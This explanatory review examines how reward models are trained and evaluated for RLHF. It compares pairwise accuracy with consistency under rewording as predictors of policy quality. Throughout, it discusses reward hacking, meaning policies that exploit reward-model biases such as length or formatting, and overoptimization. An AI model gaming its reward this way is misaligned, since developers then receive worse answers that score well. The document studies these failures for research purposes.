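# Does a reward model's consistency predict policy quality and reward hacking?

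## What are reward models, and what does it mean for one to be consistent?

A reward model is a program, usually a fine-tuned language model, that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score for quality. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because no formula measures most of what people want from an answer, such as helpfulness, tact and a sensible length, and because human raters cannot score every answer that a training run produces. Developers collect a limited set of human judgments, train a reward model to imitate them, and then use it to score new answers. The language model that produces the answers is called the policy. Developers use the scores either to choose which of its answers a user sees or to update its weights.

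Researchers usually compare reward models by how often they agree with human labels. But many reward models that score well on that measure also judge an answer differently when someone rewords or reformats it without changing its meaning. It is unclear how much this matters when training a policy with one of these models.

### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one that people preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the standard method from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of comparisons. Every item i has a hidden score r_i, and the probability that a judge picks i over j depends only on the difference:

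P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To produce the scores, developers take a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the response into one number. They then adjust the weights to minimise, over all labelled pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model assigns it a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

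The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. The loss also doesn't measure why a model scores one response above another. If raters tended to pick longer responses, a model can lower its loss by favoring length, just as it can by detecting errors.

The labels are also noisy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

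Some reward models don't use the linear layer. Instead, a language model reads the responses and writes or signals a verdict, which developers use as the reward. These generative judges also count as reward models here.

The usual measure for all these reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Ranking a pair correctly by 0.01 points counts as much as ranking it correctly by 5.

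### What the policy does with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This amounts to a new policy, and researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far it has drifted from the starting one. The KL divergence is the average, over responses y from the new policy, of log( new(y) / start(y) ), where new(y) and start(y) are the probabilities that the two policies give to y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

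For best-of-n the drift has a neat formula, and the derivation is short. Suppose that no two responses tie and that the policy practically never repeats itself. Let u, between 0 and 1, be the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, u is uniform. For the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 samples must all fall below it. The average logarithm of that density is

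KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.6 nats at n = 4, about 3.2 nats at n = 64 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. In their toy case, a policy has two equally likely answers, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The formula is close to the true divergence when samples are unlikely to repeat, so 3.2 nats should be about right for essays but far too high for yes-or-no questions.

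Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy's weights instead. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser shifts probability toward answers with high scores. Leaving aside an optional extra term for pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. On average the second term equals β times the KL divergence, so the policy pays for drifting. The InstructGPT team added it to limit the damage from optimising an imperfect reward model too hard. In theory the best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). At β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 7. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Real training only approaches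 this optimum, but the expression shows that the size of a score gap matters in RLHF. Best-of-n, by contrast, depends only on which response comes out on top.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a more recent algorithm that compares rewards within a group. The policy samples several responses to the same prompt, and response i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

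as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set it out, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. A KL term often remains, but GRPO adds it to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, according to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small inconsistencies in a reward model's scores. If four equally good answers score 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 2 and 3. When the real differences in a group are small, accidents of wording can therefore supply most of the training signal. Some variants of GRPO skip this division, so small differences in score produce small advantages.

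### Overoptimization

With enough optimization, any of these methods will keep raising the reward while the answers get worse. Plotting this requires a measure of true quality at every point along the curve, and human ratings are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a second reward model in place of human raters.

They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and declared its scores to be the truth, the "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. On those labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as they went. For best-of-n the gold score followed

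R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The curve starts with slope α and peaks at d = α/(2β). At d = α/β the gain is gone, and beyond that point the selected answers are worse than the policy's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to n = 60,000, around 10 nats, where it still fitted. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their decline came later and more gently.

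Reinforcement learning followed a related curve, d(α − β log d), and needed far more KL for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods have optimised. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, although this may depend on training settings.

The models belong to the GPT-3 generation, so the fitted constants are mostly of historical interest. The design also measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. It does not measure the gold model's own errors about human preferences.

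### The two halves of consistency

A consistent reward model keeps its judgment when the meaning stays the same, and changes it when the meaning changes.

A reward model is invariant if its judgment stays the same when its input is edited without changing the meaning. In an example from *reWordBench*, a benchmark of reworded inputs by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The better response is "Dolphin and shark." The worse one talks about common ocean animals and lists three. Suppose the prompt and both responses are paraphrased, so that the prompt asks for two species that inhabit the sea and the better response reads "Shark and dolphin." The better response should still win. Wu and colleagues mainly require the ranking to stay the same, not the exact score, because an edit such as wrapping a response in quotation marks can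 reasonably lower its score for style. If both responses are edited in the same way, their order should not change.

Consistency also requires sensitivity, meaning that an answer's score should drop when a small change to the question makes the answer wrong. To test this, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built Contrast Instructions, a set of pairs of similar questions with different answers. In one pair, the first question asks for the primary colours in the subtractive model, which are cyan, magenta and yellow, and the second asks for those in the additive model, which are red, green and blue. A reward model should give "cyan, magenta and yellow" a lower score as an answer to the second question than to the first.

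A reward model can ignore changes that don't matter and still fail to respond to changes that do. One that returned 1.0 for every input would be perfectly invariant and useless. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found a milder case when it tested two process reward models, which score the individual steps of a worked solution. Rephrasing a maths solution or changing its wordiness moved the reward by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of samples in both models. When the solutions were paired with unrelated questions, the reward from the Skywork model typically fell by about 0.8, while the reward from the Qwen model hardly moved. A test of invariance alone would have rated the two models about equal.

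*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of an answer into causal ones, which make it better or worse (factuality, relevance), and spurious ones, which only correlated with preferences in the training data (length, formatting). Under this definition, true quality depends only on the prompt and the causal features, so a good reward model's score responds to the causal features and stays the same when only the spurious ones change.

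Applying this definition takes judgment because nobody has a complete list of spurious features, and they are hard to separate from causal ones. Making an answer clearer, for example, often changes its length. An invariance test therefore depends on the assumption that the edit did not change the answer's quality.

### Right ranking, unstable score

Pairwise accuracy can miss all of this. In a hypothetical example, a reward model gives 3.0 to a correct answer written as a bulleted list and 1.0 to a wrong answer written as a paragraph. Rewriting the correct answer as a paragraph with the same content lowers its score to 1.2. Pairwise accuracy counts both rankings as correct, even though bullets accounted for 1.8 of the original 2-point margin and correctness for only 0.2. If bullets add as much to the wrong answer, it scores 2.8 as a list and beats the correct paragraph.

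If a tester adds bullets to both responses, the bonus cancels out and the ranking holds, so the test misses the shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on training reward models not to use such shortcuts, edits only the preferred response and records the absolute change in the margin and whether the preference flipped. In the example, the margin changes by 1.8 and the preference doesn't flip.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) separates consistency from accuracy in another way. It uses only pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, then looks for meaning-preserving versions that reverse the ranking. Accuracy on the original pairs is 100% by construction, so every reversal is an inconsistency. The paraphrases, though, come from a gradient-guided search that stops once the ranking flips. Their reversal rate therefore measures how often an adversary could find a flip, which may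 be very different from how often ordinary rewording causes one.

### Random instability and systematic bias

Suppose bullets change scores by 1.8 points in each of two reward models. In the first, every answer gains 1.8. In the second, half of the answers gain 1.8 and half lose 1.8, with no pattern to which ones gain. The average absolute change is the same for both models, and so is the *DynaCF* margin change, which ignores the sign. The average signed change is 1.8 in the first and zero in the second. A policy trained against the first model can raise its score on any prompt by writing bullets, while one trained against the second has no such rule to learn.

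The constant shift is systematic bias, and the patternless one is random instability. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction in their survey of 58 studies of verifiers, the automatic checkers that mark an answer right or wrong during training. They count an error as random if it is independent of the question and the response, given whether the response is correct, and as systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid only systematic errors. If a checker's errors are random, and it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 10% and b = 20%, training still favors right answers, but the difference in reward is 70% of what it would be without errors. This calculation assumes rewards of 0 or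 1, and extending the distinction to graded reward models is an inference, though a natural one.

"Random" here means random across texts, since a reward model with a scalar output normally gives the same text the same score every time. Knowing how a paraphrase changed one answer's score does not help predict how it will change the next one's. This randomness still does harm, because selecting for high scores favours answers that scored high by luck. Gao and colleagues showed that if the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)), or one half if the variances are equal.

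Under their assumptions (normally distributed quality, and noise that is either normal or bounded), true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly, so such noise cannot produce the downturn they observed. They attribute the downturn mainly to the proxy failing on responses unlike its training data. In their example, longer answers may always have been better in training, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

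Biases of this kind can start with the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks tolerate a good deal of random label noise, but that when raters' own condition shifts their choices in one direction, training is likely to build that shift into the reward model. Reward models can also have biases other than length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some respond to position, and others reward or penalise an answer for resembling the writing style of a particular language model.

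### Two claims to test

One claim is that a reward model's consistency predicts outcomes better than its accuracy does. Shen and colleagues state a version of this claim, that a more inconsistent reward model produces a less accurate and less useful chatbot when used in training. To compare the two predictors, one would measure the consistency and accuracy of a range of reward models, use each model to select or train the same starting policy, and see which measurement better predicts the true quality of the results.

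The other claim is that policies exploit the features that their reward model over-weights. Wu and colleagues largely assume this when they write that policies will actively exploit whatever a reward model has overfitted to. Testing this claim requires the signed score change for each feature and a count of how often each feature appears in the policy's answers before and after training.

Either claim could hold without the other. A reward model with a lot of random instability might yield a mediocre policy that doesn't exploit any specific flaw. A reward model that passes every perturbation test might still give too much weight to a feature that the tests didn't perturb.

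## How well does pairwise accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Consistency is worth measuring as a predictor only if it does better than pairwise accuracy, which developers already know for most reward models. Published correlations between accuracy and the quality of the selected or trained policy range from below zero to 0.87. Much of this variation depends on which reward models the researchers picked and how they optimised the policy.

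### Policies scored by another reward model

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Every one of the ten took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they optimised the policy against the proxy and recorded

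share of gain kept = (G(π) − G(π₀)) / (G(π*) − G(π₀))

where G is the average gold reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* a policy optimised directly against the gold reward with the same settings. A value of 1 means that the proxy's errors cost nothing. A negative value means that optimization made the policy worse.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, an early and widely used collection of labelled pairs. The Spearman (rank) correlation between accuracy and the share of gain kept was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, which they ran without a KL penalty. They call the relationship weak. Although the correlations are fairly high, policies optimised against equally accurate reward models could differ widely in quality. The ninety pairs also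 all come from the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than ninety independent pairs would.

If reward models erred only at random, equal accuracy would mean equal results. When quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, as Gao and colleagues showed. Wen and colleagues worked out numerically how this fraction, f, relates to accuracy, though their integral also has a closed form:

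accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√f) / π

An accuracy of 65% corresponds to f = 0.21, 75% to 0.5 and 90% to 0.90. Under these assumptions, accuracy alone determines the outcome, so no other test of the reward model could add information. The best-of-n data did not follow this curve. As n grew, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy when one model was the gold reward, but it fell for nearly all of them when another model was, even where the accuracies were similar. The two cases differed in something other than independent noise that accuracy did not measure.

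Flipping labels at random probably makes a reward model noisier without adding a new bias, such as one toward long answers. These ten models may therefore differ less in systematic bias than reward models that separate teams build from separate data, so accuracy may seem to predict policy quality better here than it would for those models.

In a side experiment, they asked GPT-4o to reword some of the test prompts without changing their meaning, then measured accuracy again. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew. It changed less under best-of-n. Reward models that were consistent across wordings would have had the same accuracy on both versions, provided that GPT-4o preserved the meaning, so accuracy seems to depend partly on how the prompts are worded.

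Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, made the stronger claim that beyond a certain point more accurate reward models produce worse policies. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality or completeness of long answers to ambiguous questions, varying the number of training steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, with PPO, stopping whenever the KL divergence passed a threshold. For all three sizes, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. The paper gives no correlation coefficient.

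The choice of judges weakens this result. Three other reward models scored the policies, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the most accurate reward models under test. A judge that gets three pairs in ten wrong can easily score the worse policy higher. Chen and colleagues also looked for the best-performing combinations of accuracy and training time, and the best of many noisy results is often partly due to luck. Their explanation doesn't fit all three tasks. The best-performing reward model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality. The experiments are decent evidence that the last few points of accuracy may not help, but poor evidence that they do harm.

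### Policies judged by people

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, replaced the gold reward model with human voters. They picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses, and each reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the "chosen" one and a response of random rank became the "rejected" one. The researchers trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones without using the reward model again. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the results over six days in September 2024.

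The nine policies got Arena scores between 1172 and 1216, while the untrained starting policy got 1178. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting policy, although the margins of error, about 10 points either way, overlap. A reward model's size was a poor predictor of its policy's score. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2's reward model produced a policy that scored 31 points higher than the 20-billion version's.

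Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to see which offline measurement would have predicted these scores. Half of it is 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other half is responses that a program can mark as correct or incorrect. Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 well-known chatbots in the right order overall had almost no predictive value, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome.

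They also tried giving more weight to each reward model's weak areas. They put accuracy in each prompt category, such as coding, maths and hard prompts, on a common scale and took a low quantile across categories instead of the average. This raised the correlation to 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak.

That may be true, but the experiment gives it little support. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, so a rise from 0.77 to 0.80 could easily be chance. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and domains, and the best of many will usually do worse on new data. And under DPO, the reward model labels a fixed set of responses once. A bias can still pass into the policy through the labels, but the policy can't learn to exploit new weaknesses during training. Frick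 and colleagues note that online methods such as PPO may put different demands on a reward model.

PPE and the final votes on the policies also come from the same website, Chatbot Arena, so a high accuracy on PPE partly reflects how well a reward model has learned the tastes of that site's users. When Frick and colleagues used Arena scores adjusted for style, the correlations with the human-vote metrics dropped slightly.

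### The same reward models under best-of-n and PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested far more reward models and compared selection with training. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. In the first five, a reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and also tests whether the reward model avoids strong preferences among them.

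In the best-of-n test, 113 reward models each picked one of the same 16 responses to each prompt. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, and the prompts came from seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. Across the reward models, the average score of the selected responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but more of those policies' responses were correct, so the choice of response mattered less. The correlation may therefore be lower for strong policies.

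For PPO, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models and the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Twelve of the reward models matched the policy, meaning they started from a Tulu model and were trained on preference data that covered the PPO prompts. (They call these reward models "on-policy", a word that usually describes responses.) Three of the twelve were deliberately made bad by training them on flipped preferences. The other nine scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can identify bad reward models for PPO but can't distinguish between the decent ones.

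Eight of those nine reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5. For these eight, the correlations recomputed from the published scores are −0.22 for PPO and 0.35 for best-of-16. Both are very uncertain because there are only eight reward models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.57 for PPO and from about −0.47 to 0.85 for best-of-16. The reward model at 55.5 produced the best PPO policy of all 17, and leaving it out changes the PPO correlation from −0.22 to +0.22. The policies also differ by only 1.2 points, which random variation between training runs could largely explain.

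Recomputing the correlations with other reward models from the same list shows how much the selection matters:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with PPO result | Correlation with best-of-16 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched, scoring 55.5 to 68.5 | 8 | −0.22 | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the one at 49.8 | 9 | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| All matched, including the three bad ones | 12 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
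| The nine decent matched ones and the five mismatched ones | 14 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Adding three deliberately bad reward models changes the PPO correlation between accuracy and policy quality from −0.72 to +0.72. Since a few terrible reward models can produce a high correlation, a single coefficient means little without the range of accuracies. The best-of-16 correlation also depends on which reward models are included, but it stays positive throughout.

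Another limitation of the PPO scores is that they provide little evidence about overoptimization. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the score of the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of training settings. This is a sensible way to measure how good a policy a reward model can produce, but it would not show whether a policy peaked and then got worse.

### Mismatched reward models

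The five mismatched reward models did much worse in PPO than expected from their accuracy. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. They had the three highest benchmark scores of the 17 reward models, from 69.5 to 72.6, and gave the three best results in best-of-16. But their PPO policies scored only 54.5 to 56.4, and the most accurate reward model improved the policy by just 0.4 points. The other two started from the Tulu model but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5, below every policy trained with the nine decent matched reward models.

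Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for these reward models with a smaller KL penalty, and the gap remained. Four other accuracy benchmarks showed the same pattern. But five reward models is a small sample, and all 17 had to share the policy's tokenizer, so the experiment doesn't cover reward models from more distant families. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B are closely related, since both are built from the same base model.

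The cause is unclear. In a separate test, reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model's family higher than other reward models ranked them. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might therefore pull a Tulu policy toward a writing style that doesn't help it on the tests. But the preference was slight, and Malik and colleagues don't test whether it explains the loss. They advise using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from the policy's own lineage, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

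### Why accuracy predicts selection better than training

The simplest reason is that best-of-n is almost the same task as an accuracy benchmark. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses, and best-of-16 requires it to pick the best of sixteen. PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank responses correctly while giving them nearly equal scores, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) links such low variance to slow training.

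Best-of-n also stays close to the starting policy. With n = 16 the KL divergence is at most 1.8 nats, and the starting policy wrote every selected response. PPO changes the policy repeatedly, so by the end the reward model may be scoring text unlike any in the benchmark pairs. Wen and colleagues found some evidence for this when they sorted test responses by gold reward. The pairs whose accuracy best predicted policy quality matched a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a top response with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy toward higher rewards, where the reward model's ability to tell good responses from very good ones matters more. Accuracy averaged over all pairs mixes the two kinds of comparison.

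In reinforcement learning, moreover, the effect of an error depends on how often the policy produces the response in question. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt, a finite list of responses and exact gradients. In the plainest version, where the responses share no features, the logit of response y (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) grows at the rate

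π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

A common response with a fairly good reward can therefore gain probability faster than a rare response with an excellent reward. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.8) 30% of the time, and a bad one (reward −1) the other 69%. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre response's logit grows at 0.30 × (0.8 + 0.44) = 0.37 and the excellent one's at 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) = 0.014, about 26 times more slowly. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response, and Shang and colleagues prove that this phase can last arbitrarily long if the excellent response starts out rare enough.

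Now suppose that the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1 as well. Its accuracy falls, because it scores mediocre and bad responses the same. But the excellent response is now the only one with an above-average reward, so training moves straight toward it. The same mistake makes best-of-16 worse. In the roughly 85% of groups of 16 that contain no excellent response, a correct reward model would almost always pick the mediocre response, while the mistaken one picks at random and gets it about 30% of the time.

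Shang and colleagues call such errors beneficial. Pairwise accuracy counts them the same as benign and harmful errors. An error is benign if the response is too improbable to affect training, or if its reward is wrong but still below the policy's average. Harmful errors give a bad response a reward above that average. This can lead to reward hacking if the reward is also higher than that of the best response, and even if it is lower, the policy may stall on the bad response for a while.

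This theory describes a very simple learner. Real policies are trained on many prompts with gradients estimated from samples, and they share parameters between responses, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of others. Shang and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on language models.

### Results from 2026

They trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, against 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, and averaged three runs for each pairing of policy and reward model. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. Across the 13 reward models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the increase in gold reward was below 0.4 for every policy and negative in some settings. They measured accuracy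 on prompts from the training set, which should have made prediction easier.

They then used the theory to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a ranking error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's current average reward. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with the outcome were still under 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not help consistently, although the theory implies that errors on them hardly matter. So either improbable responses were not a large part of the problem with these data, or the theory leaves out something important about real training. The pattern was similar when they changed the prompts or the gold reward model, measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, or had a GPT model compare the policies' answers.

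This result differs greatly from Wen and colleagues' 0.61 for PPO. The reward models in that study came from one base model and one dataset and differed mainly in label noise, while these 13 were more varied. The same reward models were also used with policies from three model families, so in at least half of the combinations the reward model and the policy came from different families. If this mismatch matters as much as it did in Malik and colleagues' study, it would lower the correlation, but Shang and colleagues don't test this.

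Other recent work also finds that accuracy is a weak guide. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of generative reward models and the results of RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes and finds that a better RewardBench score does not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise reward scores by making responses longer, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that such vulnerability to reward hacking matters more than benchmark accuracy. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims a much higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve.

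The length of policy training can also change which reward model looks better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge, one off the shelf and one trained further as a judge. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy with the further-trained judge reached the higher peak, 803 Elo points (a rating from pairwise comparisons), but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy with the further-trained judge was ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476. In a separate comparison of judge checkpoints, the most accurate one was not necessarily the best to train with.

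For best-of-n across a wide range of reward models, pairwise accuracy correlates with policy quality at about 0.75 to 0.87, so consistency has little room to do better. For reinforcement learning with varied reward models, the correlation is 0.4 or less, and a better predictor would be useful. Showing that consistency is better would still be hard with samples of the usual size. With 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. A convincing study would need more than 13 reward models, and it would have to compute the correlations for accuracy and consistency on the same reward models and policies, since a change of sample alone can reverse a correlation's sign.

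## Why might consistency reveal what accuracy misses?

Pairwise accuracy depends on the test pairs as well as on the reward model. If the answers in a benchmark hardly differ in some irrelevant feature, a reward model can give that feature far too much weight and still rank nearly every pair correctly. The errors appear once a policy writes answers that differ more in that feature. A perturbation test changes the feature directly, so it can measure the weight even if the feature varies little in the benchmark. An invented example with normal distributions shows how large the difference can be, although no real reward model is this simple.

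### One reward model with two accuracies

Let q be the quality of an answer, with variance 1. Let z be the amount of some irrelevant feature, say cheerfulness, which is independent of q and has standard deviation s. Both average zero. The reward is

r = q + wz

where w is the weight that the reward model wrongly gives to cheerfulness. Since wz is normal and independent of q, the earlier formula for accuracy under independent normal noise applies:

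accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin( 1/√(1 + w²s²) ) / π

Accuracy equals 1 − arctan(ws)/π, so it depends only on the product of w and s. Suppose w = 1, meaning a unit of cheerfulness earns as much reward as a unit of quality. If the benchmark answers are about equally cheerful, with s = 0.3, accuracy is 91%. If the policy's answers vary more in cheerfulness, with s = 1, accuracy on those answers is 75%.

Suppose a tester rewrites an answer to be one unit more cheerful without changing its quality. The reward rises by exactly w, whatever s is, and the rise is the same whether the answer comes from the benchmark or the policy.

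A benchmark can also miss the bias because cheerfulness and quality are correlated in its pairs. Gao and colleagues point out that length may be correlated with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer, in which case selecting for length doesn't improve the answers. In the example, if q and z have a correlation of 0.8 in the benchmark and s = 1, the accuracy is 90% instead of 75%. Such a correlation might arise if stronger chatbots wrote the better answers and were also more cheerful. It could easily be absent among several answers from one policy to one prompt.

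### What selection and training do with the bias

If quality and cheerfulness are normally distributed, the theoretical optimum of RLHF, which weights each answer by e^(r/β), shifts their averages without changing their spreads. Average quality rises by 1/β and average cheerfulness by ws²/β. The rise in cheerfulness depends on s² because training can only favor cheerful answers to the extent that the policy's answers differ in cheerfulness.

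So far the extra cheerfulness is harmless. Suppose instead that each unit costs the user c units of value, so that the true value of an answer is q − cz. The average true value then changes by

(1 − cws²) / β

The sign of this expression doesn't depend on β. If cws² is greater than 1, training makes the policy worse however strong the KL penalty is, though a stronger penalty reduces the damage.

For best-of-64, the highest of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.34. The average quality of the selected answer is 2.34/√(1 + w²s²), and its average cheerfulness is ws² times that. With w = 1 and c = 2, the changes are:

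| Average change in | Training, s = 0.3 | Training, s = 1 | Best-of-64, s = 0.3 | Best-of-64, s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality, q | 1/β | 1/β | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Cheerfulness, z | 0.09/β | 1/β | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| True value, q − 2z | 0.82/β | −1/β | 1.8 | −1.7 |

The same reward model improves one policy and harms the other, and the policies differ only in how much their cheerfulness varies.

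### The same accuracy from random errors

A reward model could instead have noise of the same size as the bias, so that r = q + ε, where ε has variance 1 and follows no describable pattern. Its accuracy on the policy's answers is again 75%, and best-of-64 again raises quality by 1.7, so neither number distinguishes it from the biased reward model.

Training can distinguish them, because a policy can learn to be cheerful on every prompt, while wordings that scored well by luck on one prompt teach it nothing useful about the next. (Strictly, the theoretical optimum would favor the lucky wordings too, but a real policy would have to find them separately for every prompt.)

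In the limiting case where the policy learns nothing from ε, its quality still rises by 1/β, and it drifts half as far from the starting policy in KL terms as it would with the biased reward model. At an equal drift of 2 nats, the noisy reward model raises quality by 2, while the biased one raises quality and cheerfulness by 1.4 each. This calculation ignores that noise would also slow training in practice.

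A perturbation test can distinguish the biased model from the noisy one only if it records the sign of each score change. Adding a unit of cheerfulness changes the biased model's scores by 1.0. If rewording an answer draws a new value of ε, the noisy model's scores change by an average of 1.13, ignoring signs. A consistency score based on absolute changes would make the noisy model look slightly worse, even though the biased model is the one that a policy can exploit.

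### When accuracy on the policy's own answers is enough

Much of the advantage of perturbation tests disappears if developers can label pairs of on-policy answers, meaning answers that the policy itself wrote. In the example, the quality gain from best-of-64 is

2.34 · sin( π(accuracy − 1/2) )

if accuracy comes from such pairs, regardless of whether the errors are biased or random. A perturbation test would add nothing to this forecast.

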